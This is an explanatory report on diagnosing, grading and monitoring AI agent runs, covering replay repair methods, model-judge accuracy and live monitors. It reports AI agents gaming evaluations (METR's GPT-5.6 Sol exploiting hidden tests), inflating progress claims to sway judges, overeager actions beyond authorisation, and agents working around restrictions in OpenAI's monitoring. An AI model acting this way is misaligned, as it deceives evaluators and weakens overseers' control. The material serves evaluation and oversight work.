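The study is good evidence that developers want replay, but weak evidence that it improves their diagnoses. All the participants came from one company, and the only direct comparison found no difference in quality. Telling whether an edit had any effect is also an unsolved problem, according to Epperson and colleagues. It would help to continue the run many times with and without the edit, but few people would do this 40 times by hand.

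### Automated tests of a diagnosis

DoVer, CausalFlow and SymTrace automate this kind of replay test in different ways, but none reports a comparison with unchanged continuations from the same step.

DoVer, which builds on AGDebugger, works on systems where one agent directs the others. It has four stages:

1. A model divides the trace wherever the directing agent made a new plan, since each plan may have failed for its own reason.
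2. For each part, a model names a suspected step.
3. A model rewrites the plan or the instruction at that step.
4. DoVer restores the saved state, makes the edit and runs the rest three times.

Ma and colleagues count the diagnosis as validated if at least two of the three runs succeed, and as refuted if the agents carried out the edit in at least two runs but made little progress. The edited reruns succeeded 17.6%, 17.6% and 27.5% of the time on three sets of failed Magentic-One runs, and 49.0% of the time on maths problems in another framework.

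Two simpler methods, which asked a model to criticise the final answer and try again, repaired none of the 26 failures in one of these sets. However, DoVer had many more chances, because it made 99 edits to runs in that set and reran each one three times.

Depending on the set, 29% to 67% of DoVer's tests were inconclusive, often because an agent could not carry out the edited instructions. In one case, DoVer told the web-browsing agent to jump to the bottom of an article, but the agent could only scroll one page at a time. Inconclusive tests like this one still exposed missing tools. After Ma and colleagues added a scrolling tool and improved the handling of PDFs, DoVer repaired three runs whose tests had been inconclusive.

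*CausalFlow* (Bonagiri, Borkar and colleagues, 2026) tests every step except the last, without first choosing a suspect. The software tries up to three small corrections at each step and marks the step as responsible if any of them leads to success. It then keeps the successful correction that changes the least text. CausalFlow repaired 555 of 1,299 failed runs (42.7%). The competing methods, Self-Refine and Self-Reflection, have a model criticise and revise its own answer.

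| Benchmark | CausalFlow | Self-Refine | Self-Reflection |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K (school maths) | 52.4% | 2.9% | 21.3% |
| MBPP (short programs) | 41.2% | 80.3% | 56.4% |
| SealQA Hard (web questions) | 21.9% | 16.7% | 17.3% |
| MedBrowseComp (medical web questions) | 44.5% | 3.8% | 6.7% |

On the two web benchmarks, Bonagiri and colleagues had a model predict whether the agent would succeed after a change, instead of rerunning the agent. A manual check of 30 repairs on each benchmark lowered the rates to 19.9% and 38.4%. On GSM8K, the trace format that CausalFlow needs reduced the agent's initial accuracy from 88.1% to 75.0%, and the repairs brought it back to 88.1%, for no net gain in accuracy.

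The model that wrote the corrections was also given the right answer and told not to use it directly. Removing the answer lowered the score by 21 percentage points on SealQA Hard and 6 on MedBrowseComp. Feedback from the grader also helps PIVOT (Zhang, Popa and colleagues, 2026), which keeps the steps before the earliest unsupported one and regenerates the rest. On shopping tasks with Claude Opus 4.6, the agent solved 50.8% without PIVOT, 55.8% when PIVOT judged its own work, and 98.3% when the benchmark's feedback identified the requirements it had missed.

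Luck is also a serious concern because CausalFlow needs only one successful rerun to mark a step as responsible. If unchanged runs recovered 20% of the time, a step given three useless corrections would have a 49% chance of being marked, and a ten-step run would almost certainly have at least one step marked by chance. The actual recovery rate on these tasks could be far lower, but measuring it would require a control that reruns them without corrections.

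Luan and colleagues ask whether repaired runs succeed because of the repair or just because they get another try. They ran 200 web tasks in each of three multi-agent frameworks and collected 536 failures. Rules and a judge model pick a suspicious step. SymTrace then replays the run up to that step, adds an instruction about the problem and continues the run.

| Method | Attempts per failure | Failures repaired |
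|---|---|---|
| Instruction at a suspicious step | 1 | 20.15% |
| Full rerun without guidance | up to 3 | 6.90% |
| Full rerun after self-criticism | up to 3 | 4.29% |
| Full rerun after another agent's criticism | up to 3 | 3.73% |
| Replay from a random step | 1 | 3.73% |
| Replay from the last step | 1 | 1.31% |

The targeted method repaired 108 failures, compared with 37 for the best alternative, and used fewer attempts. Replaying from a random step repaired few failures, so getting another try alone doesn't explain the result. But the targeted method both chooses the step and adds an instruction, so the test can't show how much each contributed.

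One full rerun reached the correct answer by a method no developer would want. The task was to work out how often it had snowed in Chicago on New Year's Eve from 2014 to 2023, and the agents could not extract the data from the web pages. On the rerun they answered 30%, but admitted that they had relied on general historical patterns.

A targeted repair doesn't always work better than starting again. *On the Limits of Execution Traces for Repairing Assertion Failures* (2026) compares the two at equal cost, using traces of short programs that a model had written. On one benchmark, showing the model a trace of its failing program fixed 26.7% of failures, while writing a new program fixed 22.4%. On another, writing a new program fixed 6.5% and showing the trace fixed 4.9%.

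Canale and Soulis gave 13 models the traces of 62 failed runs in the simulated shop, averaging 66 steps. Each model named one step and a replacement action, and the software then continued the run five times with the replacement and five times without it. The best model, Grok 4.7, raised the success rate by 51.3 percentage points and the lowest-scoring model raised it by 32.3, though none of the differences between models was statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons. There were five failures that no model repaired.

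These results are encouraging for automated diagnosis, but Canale and Soulis kept only failures that seldom went away by themselves. A company's failures will include many that go away by themselves.

### Choosing which steps to replay

Testing every step can require thousands of replays. With 66 steps, three possible changes per step and 20 continuations per change, a developer would need 3,960 continuations, not counting controls. The methods for finding a suspected step can shorten the list of steps to test, since reading a trace requires no replay.

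In *Knowledge-Based Zero-Replay Debugging of Multi-Agent LLM Traces*, Cha, Weon and Kang (2026) predict what replay would find. They first replayed many traces with one event removed at a time and measured how much the result and the later steps changed. They then trained a small statistical model to rank events by this effect, using 13 features of each event, such as its links to other events and signs of uncertainty. The ranking takes milliseconds on an ordinary processor and doesn't use a language model.

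On types of trace absent from its training data, its top five events included 93% of those with large effects. A method that used replay found 91% and needed an average of 11.8 replays per trace. Picking five events at random found 45%, so this task is much easier than finding one decisive error in a long trace.

The predictor also estimates a step's influence, and an influential step can be correct. The list of files in step 1 of the Lyon run was correct, but removing it would change everything that followed. Cha and colleagues therefore offer the ranking as a guide to choosing which steps to replay when the number of replays is limited. A developer would still have to judge whether an influential step was wrong and test a correction. The savings also depend on having enough replayed traces to train the predictor.

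### What a successful repair shows

In the Lyon example, opening the final file at step 2, from that saved state, was enough to raise the success rate from 20% to 65%. This doesn't prove that step 2 was the only cause. An instruction to check the answer against the final file before replying might have worked as well, and so might deleting the draft before the run.

Canale and Soulis describe a case where changes at two steps helped. An agent had calculated a customer's compensation for late deliveries but sent an incomplete email.

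| Change | Success with the change | Success without it |
|---|---|---|
| Step 34: look up another order | 3 of 5 | 0 of 5 |
| Step 42: refund a different amount | 0 of 5 | 3 of 5 |
| Step 43: send a corrected e-mail | 5 of 5 | 1 of 5 |

Rewriting the e-mail repaired the run at the end, while looking up the order gave the agent information it had missed nine steps earlier. A developer who wants to prevent the mistake may learn more from the order lookup, even though the e-mail rewrite scored higher. With only five continuations per group, the evidence for any single change is weak. Fisher's exact test gives a two-sided p of about 0.05 for the e-mail and 0.17 for each of the other changes.

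A change can also succeed because it reveals the answer. If the developer edited a message in the Lyon run to read "the final file has 437 shipped orders", nearly every continuation would succeed, and the developer would learn nothing about the original mistake. Canale and Soulis limit this by allowing only one replacement action and deleting free-text explanations from it. DoVer and AGDebugger allow edits to whole messages, so their users have to check what each edit reveals.

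A correct diagnosis can also fail its test if the correction is poor or the run contains a second mistake. Ma and colleagues' train example is unusually clear because the diagnosis contradicted the trace. A developer should try at least one other correction before rejecting a plausible diagnosis.

A repaired run also doesn't show that a fix will work on other tasks. The developer can't open the right file for the agent every month, so the lasting fix would probably be an instruction to prefer files marked "final". But April's files might be called "april_v2" and "april_checked", which would make the instruction useless. To test whether the fix works more widely, the developer has to run the old and new versions of the agent several times each on a range of tasks, including tasks the old version already handled. The new instruction could easily break a task that asks how the draft differs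 from the final version.

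## Grading runs from their traces

To find out whether a new version of an agent is better than the old one, a team has to grade many runs of each. Outcome grading scores a run by its final result, such as a record in a database, while process grading scores it by the steps in its trace, so the same run can pass one and fail the other.

### What each kind of grading measures

Suppose the shop requires its refund agent to check that an order is eligible before refunding it. In one run, the agent skips the check and refunds the right amount for an order that happens to be eligible. An outcome grader passes the run because the payment is correct, but a process grader fails it because the trace contains no eligibility check. The agent would probably have refunded an ineligible order too.

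Mohammadi (2026), in *trajectory-judge*, built a simulated support desk to study faults like this one. The software produced 300 faulty runs, each by changing one step of a correct run and replaying the result. Of these, 175 still ended with the refund or handover to staff that the case required, so a check of the final state would have passed them. Mohammadi chose the mix of faults, so the proportion doesn't indicate how often real agents get the right result in the wrong way.

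Process grading fails acceptable runs when the person who wrote the criteria considered only one route. Mohammadi also tried a rule that required the desk's tools in a fixed order. It caught all 50 runs in which the wrong tool had replaced the right one and flagged none of 100 correct runs, but those correct runs came from a script that always used the required order. Among runs by a real agent, the rule flagged 27 of the 47 that had broken none of the desk's other rules.

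Users want to know whether the job got done, and an outcome grade shows that. A process grade can show whether the agent followed the rules and how far it got before failing. *OSWorld-Pro* (2026), a benchmark for agents that operate a computer, uses process grades. For every step, a judge records which subgoal the agent was pursuing, whether that subgoal was feasible at the time and whether the agent made progress towards it.

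Outcome grading is enough when a program can check the result and any route to it is acceptable. The Lyon agent only read files and reported a number, so its manager could reasonably grade it on the number alone. A team needs both outcome and trace grading when an agent can move money, change data or reach the right result by cheating. The team should keep the two scores separate, since an average would let a correct payment make up for a skipped check.

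| | Steps pass | Steps fail |
|---|---|---|
| Result passes | The run is probably good | The agent broke a rule, cheated or got lucky, or the criteria exclude a valid route |
| Result fails | A tool or the task may be faulty, or the criteria miss the mistake | The agent probably made an ordinary mistake |

The runs where the scores disagree are the best ones for a person to read, because they expose faults in the graders as well as in the agent.

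### How cheating changed the measurement of GPT-5.6 Sol

When METR (2026), a non-profit that evaluates AI models, tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June, the result depended almost entirely on how METR graded the runs in which the model cheated.

METR was measuring the model's 50% time horizon. This is the task length, measured by how long a human expert would need, at which METR predicts the model will succeed half the time. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes the method. METR gives the agent well over a hundred tasks, mostly in software, machine learning and cybersecurity, and runs each one six times. It then fits a curve that predicts the chance of success from task length, and finds where the curve crosses 50%.

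| Treatment of runs with cheating | Estimated horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count them as failures (METR's standard method) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard them | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count them as successes | over 270 hours | not given |

Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* points out that the lowest figure puts the model roughly level with Claude Opus 4.6, and the highest is nearly seven weeks of full-time human work.

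An invented example shows why the figures differ so much. Suppose an agent makes 12 attempts at tasks that take a person 20 hours. It solves four honestly, cheats on six and fails two. Its success rate is 4/12 = 33% if cheating counts as failure, 4/6 = 67% if the team discards the cheating runs, and 10/12 = 83% if cheating counts as success. So the task length at which the agent succeeds half the time is below 20 hours under the first treatment and above 20 hours under the other two.

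Discarding the runs assumes that, without cheating, the agent would have done as well on those attempts as on the others. If it cheats mostly when it is stuck, the remaining runs overstate its ability. Discarding also left METR with no data for several of its most informative long tasks, which is why the interval is so wide. Counting cheating as failure can understate ability, since a model that takes a shortcut might have been able to do the work honestly.

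METR does not consider any of the three figures robust. It regards measurements above 16 hours as unreliable with its current tasks, and The Decoder reports that only five of the 228 tasks are that long. METR concluded from other benchmark scores and the long-term trend that the model was probably not far beyond the state of the art in software and research work.

METR defines cheating on its tasks as improving the score by exploiting a bug in the test environment or using a strategy that the task disallows. In one run, GPT-5.6 Sol packaged exploits in its intermediate submissions to reveal information about a hidden test suite. In another, it extracted hidden source code that gave the expected answer. A grader that looked only at results would have passed both runs.

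METR usually looks for such runs in two stages. Language models and keyword searches flag suspicious runs, and staff flag others by hand. Several human reviewers then check the flagged runs and decide whether to change their scores. METR detected a higher rate of cheating in GPT-5.6 Sol than in any public model it had tested with the same type of harness. But unflagged runs keep their original scores, and METR doesn't estimate how many cheating runs it missed. It also suspects that the wording of tasks and prompts affects how often models cheat. OpenAI had to approve the post before publication, though METR says it changed no conclusions as a result.

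### Building a grader

The best way to prepare for writing criteria is to read traces, both known failures and a random sample. Zhang, Wang and Lei (2026), in *Catching One in Five*, describe what can happen when the criteria don't match the agent's actual problems. They studied an agent that takes orders for a Singapore coffee brand. A model judge scored its test conversations on whether the agent understood the customer's intent, kept to the brand's voice and personalised its replies.

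People who read the conversations in full found 30 recurring problems. Half of these problems, such as losing track of the cart or mishandling a confirmation, were in areas the judge had no category for. In one conversation, the customer asked what was in the cart, mentioned a newly discovered dairy allergy and told the agent to confirm the order anyway. The judge filed this type of conversation under "brand voice", although a grader has to compare the allergy with the cart to judge the agent's response.

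The judge had often flagged the problems. In 220 conversations it wrote 125 notes about suspected bugs, 114 of which concerned the cart or confirmation, and it filed 113 of those under brand voice. The notes had no effect because the automatic check that could block a release didn't use the judge's scores. That check failed a conversation only if the agent crashed, gave no response or broke a fixed assertion, and it passed all 220. In one batch of 100 conversations it caught none of the 23 defects that people confirmed. Adding the missing categories would have helped only if someone had also connected the scores to the check.

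Each criterion should name the evidence that settles it. "The agent handled the refund properly" leaves every grader to decide what "properly" means. For the refund agent, a team might write:

| Criterion | Evidence | Grader |
|---|---|---|
| The agent confirmed eligibility before paying | A result of "eligible" that comes before the refund call | Fixed rule |
| It paid the authorised amount | The amounts in the eligibility result and the refund call | Fixed rule |
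| The refund exists | A matching record in the payment system | Fixed rule |
| The reply promises nothing that the tool results don't support | The reply and all the tool results | Model judge |

The first criterion requires one check before one action and doesn't restrict the agent's other steps. This avoids the problem with Mohammadi's fixed-order rule, which would have failed an agent for reading the refund policy before looking up the customer.

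Fixed rules take almost no compute to run and give the same answer every time, so they make sense wherever the evidence has a regular form. Mohammadi wrote eight such rules for the support desk. They caught every fault of four types and none of two others, with no false alarms on the 100 correct runs. One of the missed types was an invented promise in the reply, which the rules missed because they didn't analyze prose.

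A team can use a model judge for criteria that depend on meaning. CAISI, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, built such a system to look for cheating in its own evaluations. Its staff first told the judges to flag too much, such as every internet search or every successful solution that differed from the intended one. People then read the flagged runs and narrowed the criteria. Reading false alarms at this stage takes some time, but a judge that starts out too lenient can miss a whole type of cheating.

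CAISI found that several changes made its judges more reliable:

- telling the judge whether the agent had succeeded, because judges struggled to work this out from the transcript
- supplying the intended solution
- giving concrete examples of what to flag and what to ignore
- using several judge models, and rewriting the criteria where they disagreed

CAISI also had each judge return the numbers of the messages that supported its decision, so a reviewer could go straight to the evidence.

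The agent has to be given the same rules that the grader enforces. In CVE-Bench, a test in which agents exploit known security flaws, CAISI had told agents not to look up "any additional information" about the flaw. But its reviewers considered it legitimate to download the target's source code, as a human researcher often would. The new instructions allow source code but prohibit published analyses and exploit code. Clearer instructions like these reduced false alarms from the judges. If agents often break a rule, CAISI suggests adding a judge that automatically fails any run that breaks it.

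Finally, the team has to compare the grader's decisions with human labels. Two people should independently label the same runs without seeing the grader's decisions, and none of those runs should have been used to write the criteria. The team then needs to calculate both the share of good runs that the grader passed and the share of bad runs that it failed, because a single agreement score can hide a serious weakness in either.

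### How often model judges are wrong

*Benchmarking LLM Judges for Mobile Agent Evaluation* (Wang, Gu et al., 2026) compared 30 judges, made by pairing six methods with five models, against human labels on 931 runs by phone agents. The judges' accuracy ranged from 76.4% to 90.9%, and they differed in the direction of their errors. *MM-ToolSandBox* (2026), which tests agents that use tools and images, compared four judges with the majority view of three people on 100 runs.

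Mohammadi's runs needed no human labels, because the software recorded which ones it had altered. The "outcome judge" read only the customer's request and the agent's reply. The "step judge" was the same model, but it read every step and had instructions to check each one.

| Judge | Runs | Agreement with people | Bad runs passed | Good runs failed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wang and colleagues: most accurate judge (Gemini 3 Flash) | 931 | 90.9% | 15% | 4% |
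| Wang and colleagues: most lenient judge (Qwen2.5-VL) | 931 | 80.1% | 40% | 2% |
| Wang and colleagues: least accurate judge (GPT-5-mini) | 931 | 76.4% | 7% | 38% |
| *MM-ToolSandBox*: strictest judge | 100 | – | 4% (2 of 56) | – |
| *MM-ToolSandBox*: a more lenient judge | 100 | – | 18% | – |
| Mohammadi: outcome judge | 400 | no human labels | 39% | 33% |
| Mohammadi: step judge | 400 | no human labels | 14% | 0% |

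For Wang and colleagues' judges, the last two columns are calculated from the published precision, recall and number of runs. With a different method, GPT-5-mini agreed with people on 90.8% of the same runs, so its low score in the table isn't due to the model alone. Most of the judges in these studies are small models or date from 2025, so current models may do better.

People judged 53% of the 931 runs successful. The most lenient judge passed about 71% of the same runs, and the least accurate passed about 36%.

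Wang and colleagues looked at the runs that at least four of five methods got wrong. With GPT-5-mini, most of these errors were successful runs that the judge marked as failures, often because it relied on the last screenshot and missed that the agent had finished the task earlier. With Qwen, 71 of 78 were failed runs that the judge marked as successes. In some of these, the agent had ignored a condition such as the "nearest" car park, and in others it had completed only part of the task.

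Fixed checks are sometimes wrong too. AndroidWorld, one of the six benchmarks in the study, grades runs with a built-in program that inspects the phone's state. The program's verdicts matched the human labels 94.6% of the time.

#### When a high detection rate means nothing

Mohammadi's outcome judge shows how misleading a detection rate can be. In four of the six types of fault, the agent's reply was identical, character for character, to the reply in the original correct run, so the outcome judge could not have detected the fault. It still flagged 34% to 76% of these runs, depending on the type. It flagged the matching correct runs exactly as often, because it was reacting to certain kinds of case whether or not anything had gone wrong.

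Mohammadi therefore scores each judge by taking the share of faulty runs it flags and subtracting the share of matching correct runs it flags. On those four types, the outcome judge scored zero and the step judge scored 100 percentage points. A smaller model with the step judge's instructions flagged 99% of all the faulty runs, but it also flagged every correct run.

The step judge was weak at checking the agent's reply. It flagged only 9 of 50 runs in which the agent had added an invented promise, even though it could read the tool results, which didn't support the promise. Taking the majority of three verdicts didn't help. A team that cares about what its agent tells customers probably needs a separate judge that checks only that.

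False alarms matter more when failures are rare. If 50 runs in 1,000 are bad, the outcome judge would catch about 31 of them but also flag about 314 good runs, so only 9% of its flags would be right. The step judge would catch 43 of the bad runs. It raised no false alarms when tested on 100 correct runs, but that sample is too small to rule out a false-alarm rate of 3.6%. At that rate, it would flag 34 good runs, and about 56% of its flags would be right.

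#### What agreement scores leave out

Two benchmarks report very high agreement between their judges and people, but each measurement has a limitation. *iPrefBench* (2026), another test of phone agents, reports that its judge agreed with people on 95.7% of individual criteria. Two people labelled 50 runs each, with no overlap, so the study can't show how often they would have agreed with each other. *Talk, Evaluate, Diagnose* (2026) gives its judge written grading notes for each subgoal and reports a Cohen's kappa (agreement corrected for chance) of 0.84 to 0.92. However, it counts cases that the human rater found ambiguous as agreement with the judge, which raises the score.

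People also disagree with each other. In Wang and colleagues' study, pairs of annotators gave the same verdict 88.4% of the time and settled their differences by discussion. *AlphaDiana* (2026), which studies agents on reasoning problems with checkable answers, had two people label the types of error in failed runs. They agreed with each other on 86.8% of labels, and a model judge agreed with them on 88.0%, averaged over the two.

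This doesn't make the judge as good as an expert, because the human labels are not very reliable. The two people agreed 86.8% of the time, but their kappa was only 0.47, which implies that chance alone would have produced about 75% agreement, presumably because most types of error are absent from most runs. The judge agreed with one person 91.5% of the time and with the other 84.5%, so if a team had hired only one of them, its view of the judge would have depended on which one.

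Zhang and colleagues give an example of people missing defects. Two annotators separately read 80 conversations with the ordering agent, and one found defects in 15 while the other found them in 9. In seven of the eight conversations they disagreed about, one annotator had missed a defect. So when a judge flags a run that people passed, someone should reread the run before counting the flag as a false alarm.

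### Whether the agent's reasoning sways the judge

A judge that reads a full trace also reads the agent's own account of what it was doing, which often helps. In one of Wang and colleagues' tests, GPT-5-mini judged runs from three screenshots each, and adding the agent's reasoning raised its accuracy from 87.1% to 88.8%. Qwen's accuracy didn't change.

An agent's written reasoning can also mislead the judge. *Gaming the Judge* (2026) tested nine judge models on 800 runs by web agents. The researchers had a model rewrite the agents' reasoning but kept every action and screenshot the same, so any change in a verdict came from the reasoning alone. False claims of progress raised GPT-4o's and GLM-4.1V's pass rates for bad runs by 20 to 30 percentage points. A more confident tone, with no new claims, usually raised pass rates for these runs by 5 to 10 points. Models that were better at interpreting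 images, such as o4-mini and GPT-5-mini, were misled less.

These increases come from deliberate rewriting, so they don't show how often ordinary reasoning misleads a judge. A smaller experiment, closer to normal use, ran two versions of one web agent on 50 tasks. One had instructions to report problems plainly, and the other to sound confident and play problems down. The two versions succeeded about equally often, but two judges overstated the confident version's success rate by 19.6 and 22.9 points. A team using either judge to compare the versions would have wrongly preferred the confident one.

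Warning the judge not to trust the agent's account cut the effect of false progress claims from 27 points to 18 for GPT-4o, and from 7.5 to 3 for o4-mini and Claude Sonnet 4. Removing the agent's reasoning eliminates the problem but makes some actions hard to interpret, and the share of successful runs that judges recognised fell by up to 13 points. The researchers suspect that such measures mostly make a judge stricter without making it better at telling good runs from bad.

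A reasonable compromise is to let the judge use the reasoning to understand what the agent was attempting, but require it to cite a tool result or screenshot for every criterion it marks as passed. Someone can then check a sample of that evidence. This only works if the recorded tool results are genuine, which a grader usually assumes.

### Correcting the pass rate for an imperfect judge

If a team knows how often its judge makes each kind of error, it can correct the overall pass rate. Let sensitivity be the share of good runs that the judge passes, and specificity the share of bad runs that it fails. The judge passes most of the good runs and, by mistake, some of the bad ones:

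observed pass rate = true pass rate × sensitivity + (1 − true pass rate) × (1 − specificity)

Solving for the true pass rate gives

true pass rate = (observed pass rate + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1).

Suppose a judge passes 70% of runs, with a sensitivity of 0.95 and a specificity of 0.80. The true pass rate is then (0.70 + 0.80 − 1) / (0.95 + 0.80 − 1) = 0.50 / 0.75, or about 67%. At that rate, about 667 of 1,000 runs are good, and the judge passes 633 of them. It also passes 67 of the 333 bad runs, for a total of 700, which matches the 70% it passed.

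Zhang and colleagues call this the Rogan–Gladen estimator, after the two researchers who published it in 1978 as a way to estimate how common a disease is from an imperfect screening test. It corrects the rates from Wang and colleagues' lenient and strict judges, 71% and 36%, to the same 53%. This agreement is unsurprising because the error rates come from the same runs, but it shows that a biased judge can still give a usable rate if someone has measured the bias.

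The correction assumes that both error rates still hold on the new runs, which may not be true if the agent, the tasks or the judge have changed since people labelled the sample. For example, a new version of the agent might report its failures more persuasively and lower the judge's specificity to 0.60. An observed 70% would then mean a true rate of about 55% ((0.70 + 0.60 − 1) / (0.95 + 0.60 − 1)). A team still using the old specificity would report 67% and could mistake a worse version for an improvement.

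The error rates are also estimates. If the team measured a specificity of 0.80 on only 50 bad runs, the 95% confidence interval is about 0.67 to 0.89. This uncertainty alone puts the corrected rate between about 60% and 70%. If the agent rarely fails, a random sample will contain few bad runs, and the team may have to label a great many runs to find 50 bad ones.

The formula gives no answer for a grader that passes everything, because a sensitivity of 1 and a specificity of 0 make the denominator zero. The release check in Zhang and colleagues' study passed every conversation, so its pass rate gave no information about how many had gone wrong. A result below 0% or above 100% usually means that the error rates don't fit the new runs or that the sample is too small.

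The correction applies to the rate, not to individual runs. In the example, the judge passed 67 bad runs, but the formula can't show which ones. A shop that wants to find the customers who didn't get their refunds still has to check the payment records.

A team that only wants to know which agent is best may not need the correction. Wang and colleagues' most lenient judge misstated agents' success rates by 17 points on average, but it ranked 24 combinations of model and benchmark in nearly the same order as people did, with a rank correlation of 0.92. Skipping the correction works only if the judge makes similar errors for every agent, so it would fail for the confident and plain-speaking web agents.

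### Turning real failures into tests

Once a developer understands a failure, a test can show whether it comes back, but many teams don't write one. Huo and colleagues note that tracing products are usually separate from automated testing frameworks, so the checks a developer makes while reading a trace rarely become repeatable tests. Chase recommends regularly copying traces from live use into a test dataset.

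A good test preserves the situation that caused the failure, without requiring the agent to repeat any particular route. For the refund run in which the agent swapped two digits, a developer would do the following:

1. Save the starting point: the customer's message, a test database that contains order 48127 but not 48172, and the agent's tools.
2. State what must be true at the end. The payment system should contain a refund for order 48127, or the reply should say that the refund has not gone through.
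3. State what must never happen on the way, such as a refund of a different order or a payment before the eligibility check.
4. Run the grader on the original failed trace and on a successful one. It should fail the first and pass the second.

Step 2 allows two acceptable endings because the same request can have several correct responses, as Huo and colleagues point out. A test that compared the reply word for word with a saved one would constantly fail good runs. The developer should also add a matching case where the order really doesn't exist. Otherwise, a change that made the agent search endlessly or guess at similar order numbers might pass the test and annoy other customers.

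One run of such a test proves little. If the agent swaps digits in 5% of runs, a single run catches the fault one time in 20, while 20 runs catch it at least once 64% of the time (1 − 0.95²⁰). The team might reject a new version after one failure in 20 if the failure is as serious as refunding the wrong order, but accept two or three if the failure is only a clumsy reply.

Cheating also calls for changes to the test environment. When CAISI's reviewers find a shortcut, they can remove the file that reveals the answer, stop the agent from editing the files that determine its score, or add hidden tests with different values. These repairs may change how hard the task is, so a team comparing scores from before and after should rerun the old agent on the repaired task.

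The grader needs tests too. CAISI reuses the labels from human review, so when someone changes the judge's instructions or model, the team can run it on the same traces and see which verdicts change. Mohammadi's method of changing one step in a correct run adds cases with known answers, as long as the team also tests the unaltered run. Live runs gradually become less like any saved collection, so Chase also recommends continually grading a sample of them. People need to label some of that sample as well, or the team won't know whether the judge's error rates have changed.

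## Monitoring a run and intervening before it ends

A grader usually reads a trace after the run is over, when a wrong refund has already gone out. A monitor, which is a program or model that reads a trace to detect unwanted behaviour, can sometimes act sooner. To help, it has to spot the problem in time, and the response has to improve the run. In experiments so far, responding well has been harder than spotting the problem.

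### From a step to a response

Suppose the shop's agent again swaps two digits of order 48127, but this time order 48172 exists and belongs to someone else, and the agent prepares to refund it. Live monitoring could catch the mistake in three stages:

1. The harness sends each step to the monitor as it happens, and holds the refund call until the monitor has checked it. It can't wait for the finished trace, which may not be ready until the agent's turn has ended.
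2. The monitor judges the step. A fixed rule can compare the order number in the refund call with the one in the customer's message, and a model can look for problems that no rule covers.
3. The harness responds to the verdict.

| Response | In the refund example | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|
| Allow | The refund goes through | Any mistake the monitor missed takes effect |
| Ask a person | Someone on the staff compares the two numbers and refuses | The customer waits, and staff may approve without looking |
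| Correct | The harness rejects the call and tells the agent that the numbers differ | The agent may ignore or misunderstand the message |
| Pause | The agent takes no more steps until someone has read the trace | Harmless runs get held up too |
| Stop | The run ends and staff take over | Work may be left half done |
| Undo | The shop reverses a refund that has already gone out | Many actions can't be reversed |

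Stopping a run is not always safe. If an agent cancels an order to replace it, and the harness stops the run before the agent places the new one, the customer ends up with no order. The developer also has to decide what happens when nobody answers a request for approval. Refusing the action is a sensible default for a payment, but an agent repairing a broken service may do more harm by waiting.

The monitor can be stricter about some actions than others. *AgentTether* (2026) describes a system that intervenes most readily before destructive actions and least readily when the agent is only gathering information. After the agent makes an expected change, the system intervenes only to break loops of repeated calls. It stops intervening once all the expected corrections are complete.

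### When to check

A team can check each action before it happens, read the accumulated run every few steps, or review the run soon after it ends.

| | Before each action | During the run | Soon after the run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delay for the agent | Each checked action waits for a verdict | None, if the monitor works alongside the agent | None |
| Cost | One check per action | Repeated readings of a growing trace | One reading per run |
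| Harm still preventable | The action itself | Later actions in the same run | Similar actions in other runs, and effects that someone can reverse |
| Main weakness | Harm that builds up over several acceptable actions | Damage done before the next reading | Anything irreversible |

Reading the whole trace after every step is expensive. In a 200-step run where each step adds 1,000 tokens, the monitor would read 20.1 million tokens. If it read the trace every five steps, it would read 5,000 × (1 + 2 + … + 40) = 4.1 million. If it read the trace only once, at the end, it would read 200,000. Reusing computation from earlier readings can reduce the price. A monitor can also read a summary of the earlier steps, but the summary may omit the detail that matters.

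The three kinds of check work well together. The shop could apply fixed rules before every refund, have a model read long runs every few steps, and review a sample of finished runs for problems the other checks missed.

### Checking each action in Claude Code

Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes a check before each action in its coding agent, which previously asked the user to approve commands and file changes. In auto mode, actions that only read files and edits inside the user's project go ahead without a model's approval. A classifier, a model that sorts actions into allowed and blocked, judges most of the others in two stages. The first is a fast filter that gives a yes-or-no verdict and leans towards blocking. If the filter flags an action, the same model reconsiders it, reasoning before it answers.

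| Error | Fast filter alone | Both stages |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary tool calls wrongly blocked (of 10,000) | 8.5% | 0.4% |
| Real "overeager" actions missed (of 52) | 6.6% | 17% |
| Synthetic attempts to leak data missed (of 1,000) | 1.8% | 5.7% |

An agent's action is overeager if it is meant to help but goes beyond what the user authorised, such as using a password the agent happened to find. The 17% is about nine actions out of 52, so the true miss rate could plausibly be between 9% and 30%. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier identified the danger but wrongly treated the user as having consented to it. For example, it could treat a request to clean up a proposed code change as permission to overwrite the code's shared history.

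The classifier reads the user's messages and the agent's tool calls, but not the agent's own text or the tool results. The agent's arguments for an action and hostile instructions on a web page therefore don't reach it. In Anthropic's tests, adding the missing text made the classifier worse at catching overeager actions. Without that text, however, the classifier can't distinguish a job number the agent found in a search result from one it made up. It could still catch the swapped digits in the refund example, because both order numbers appear in text it reads.

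When the classifier blocks an action, the agent receives the reason and an instruction to find a safer approach without trying to bypass the block. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, the harness pauses the run and prompts the user. If there is no user, it ends the run. A false alarm therefore usually leads to one retry instead of ending the run.

### OpenAI's monitoring of its own agents

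In March 2026, OpenAI reported that it was monitoring 99.9% of the traffic from its internal coding agents. The rest came mainly from custom or local setups. The monitor, GPT-5.4 Thinking, received everything the agent had seen and done, including its tool calls and chain of thought. More serious cases went to a person for review within 30 minutes.

Most of this review happened after the action. A coding agent can take dozens more steps in half an hour, so a reviewer could limit the damage or prevent a repeat, but often couldn't prevent the action that raised the alert. The monitor had found agents working around restrictions and trying to upload files to the public internet. OpenAI said it had found no real cases of sabotage or scheming, and that its agents seemed too eager to complete their assigned task.

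The monitor flagged everything that employees had reported independently, along with problems they had not reported. This is encouraging, but employees report only what they notice, so the comparison can't reveal problems that both missed. Planting known misbehaviour in some runs would be a harder test. Using a company's newest model to monitor agents built on the same model is also risky, because the two might share blind spots or, in the worst case, cooperate. OpenAI reduces this risk by running several monitors, including older models, over each run. A monitor that reads chain of thought also depends on that text remaining readable and accurately reflecting the agent's reasoning.

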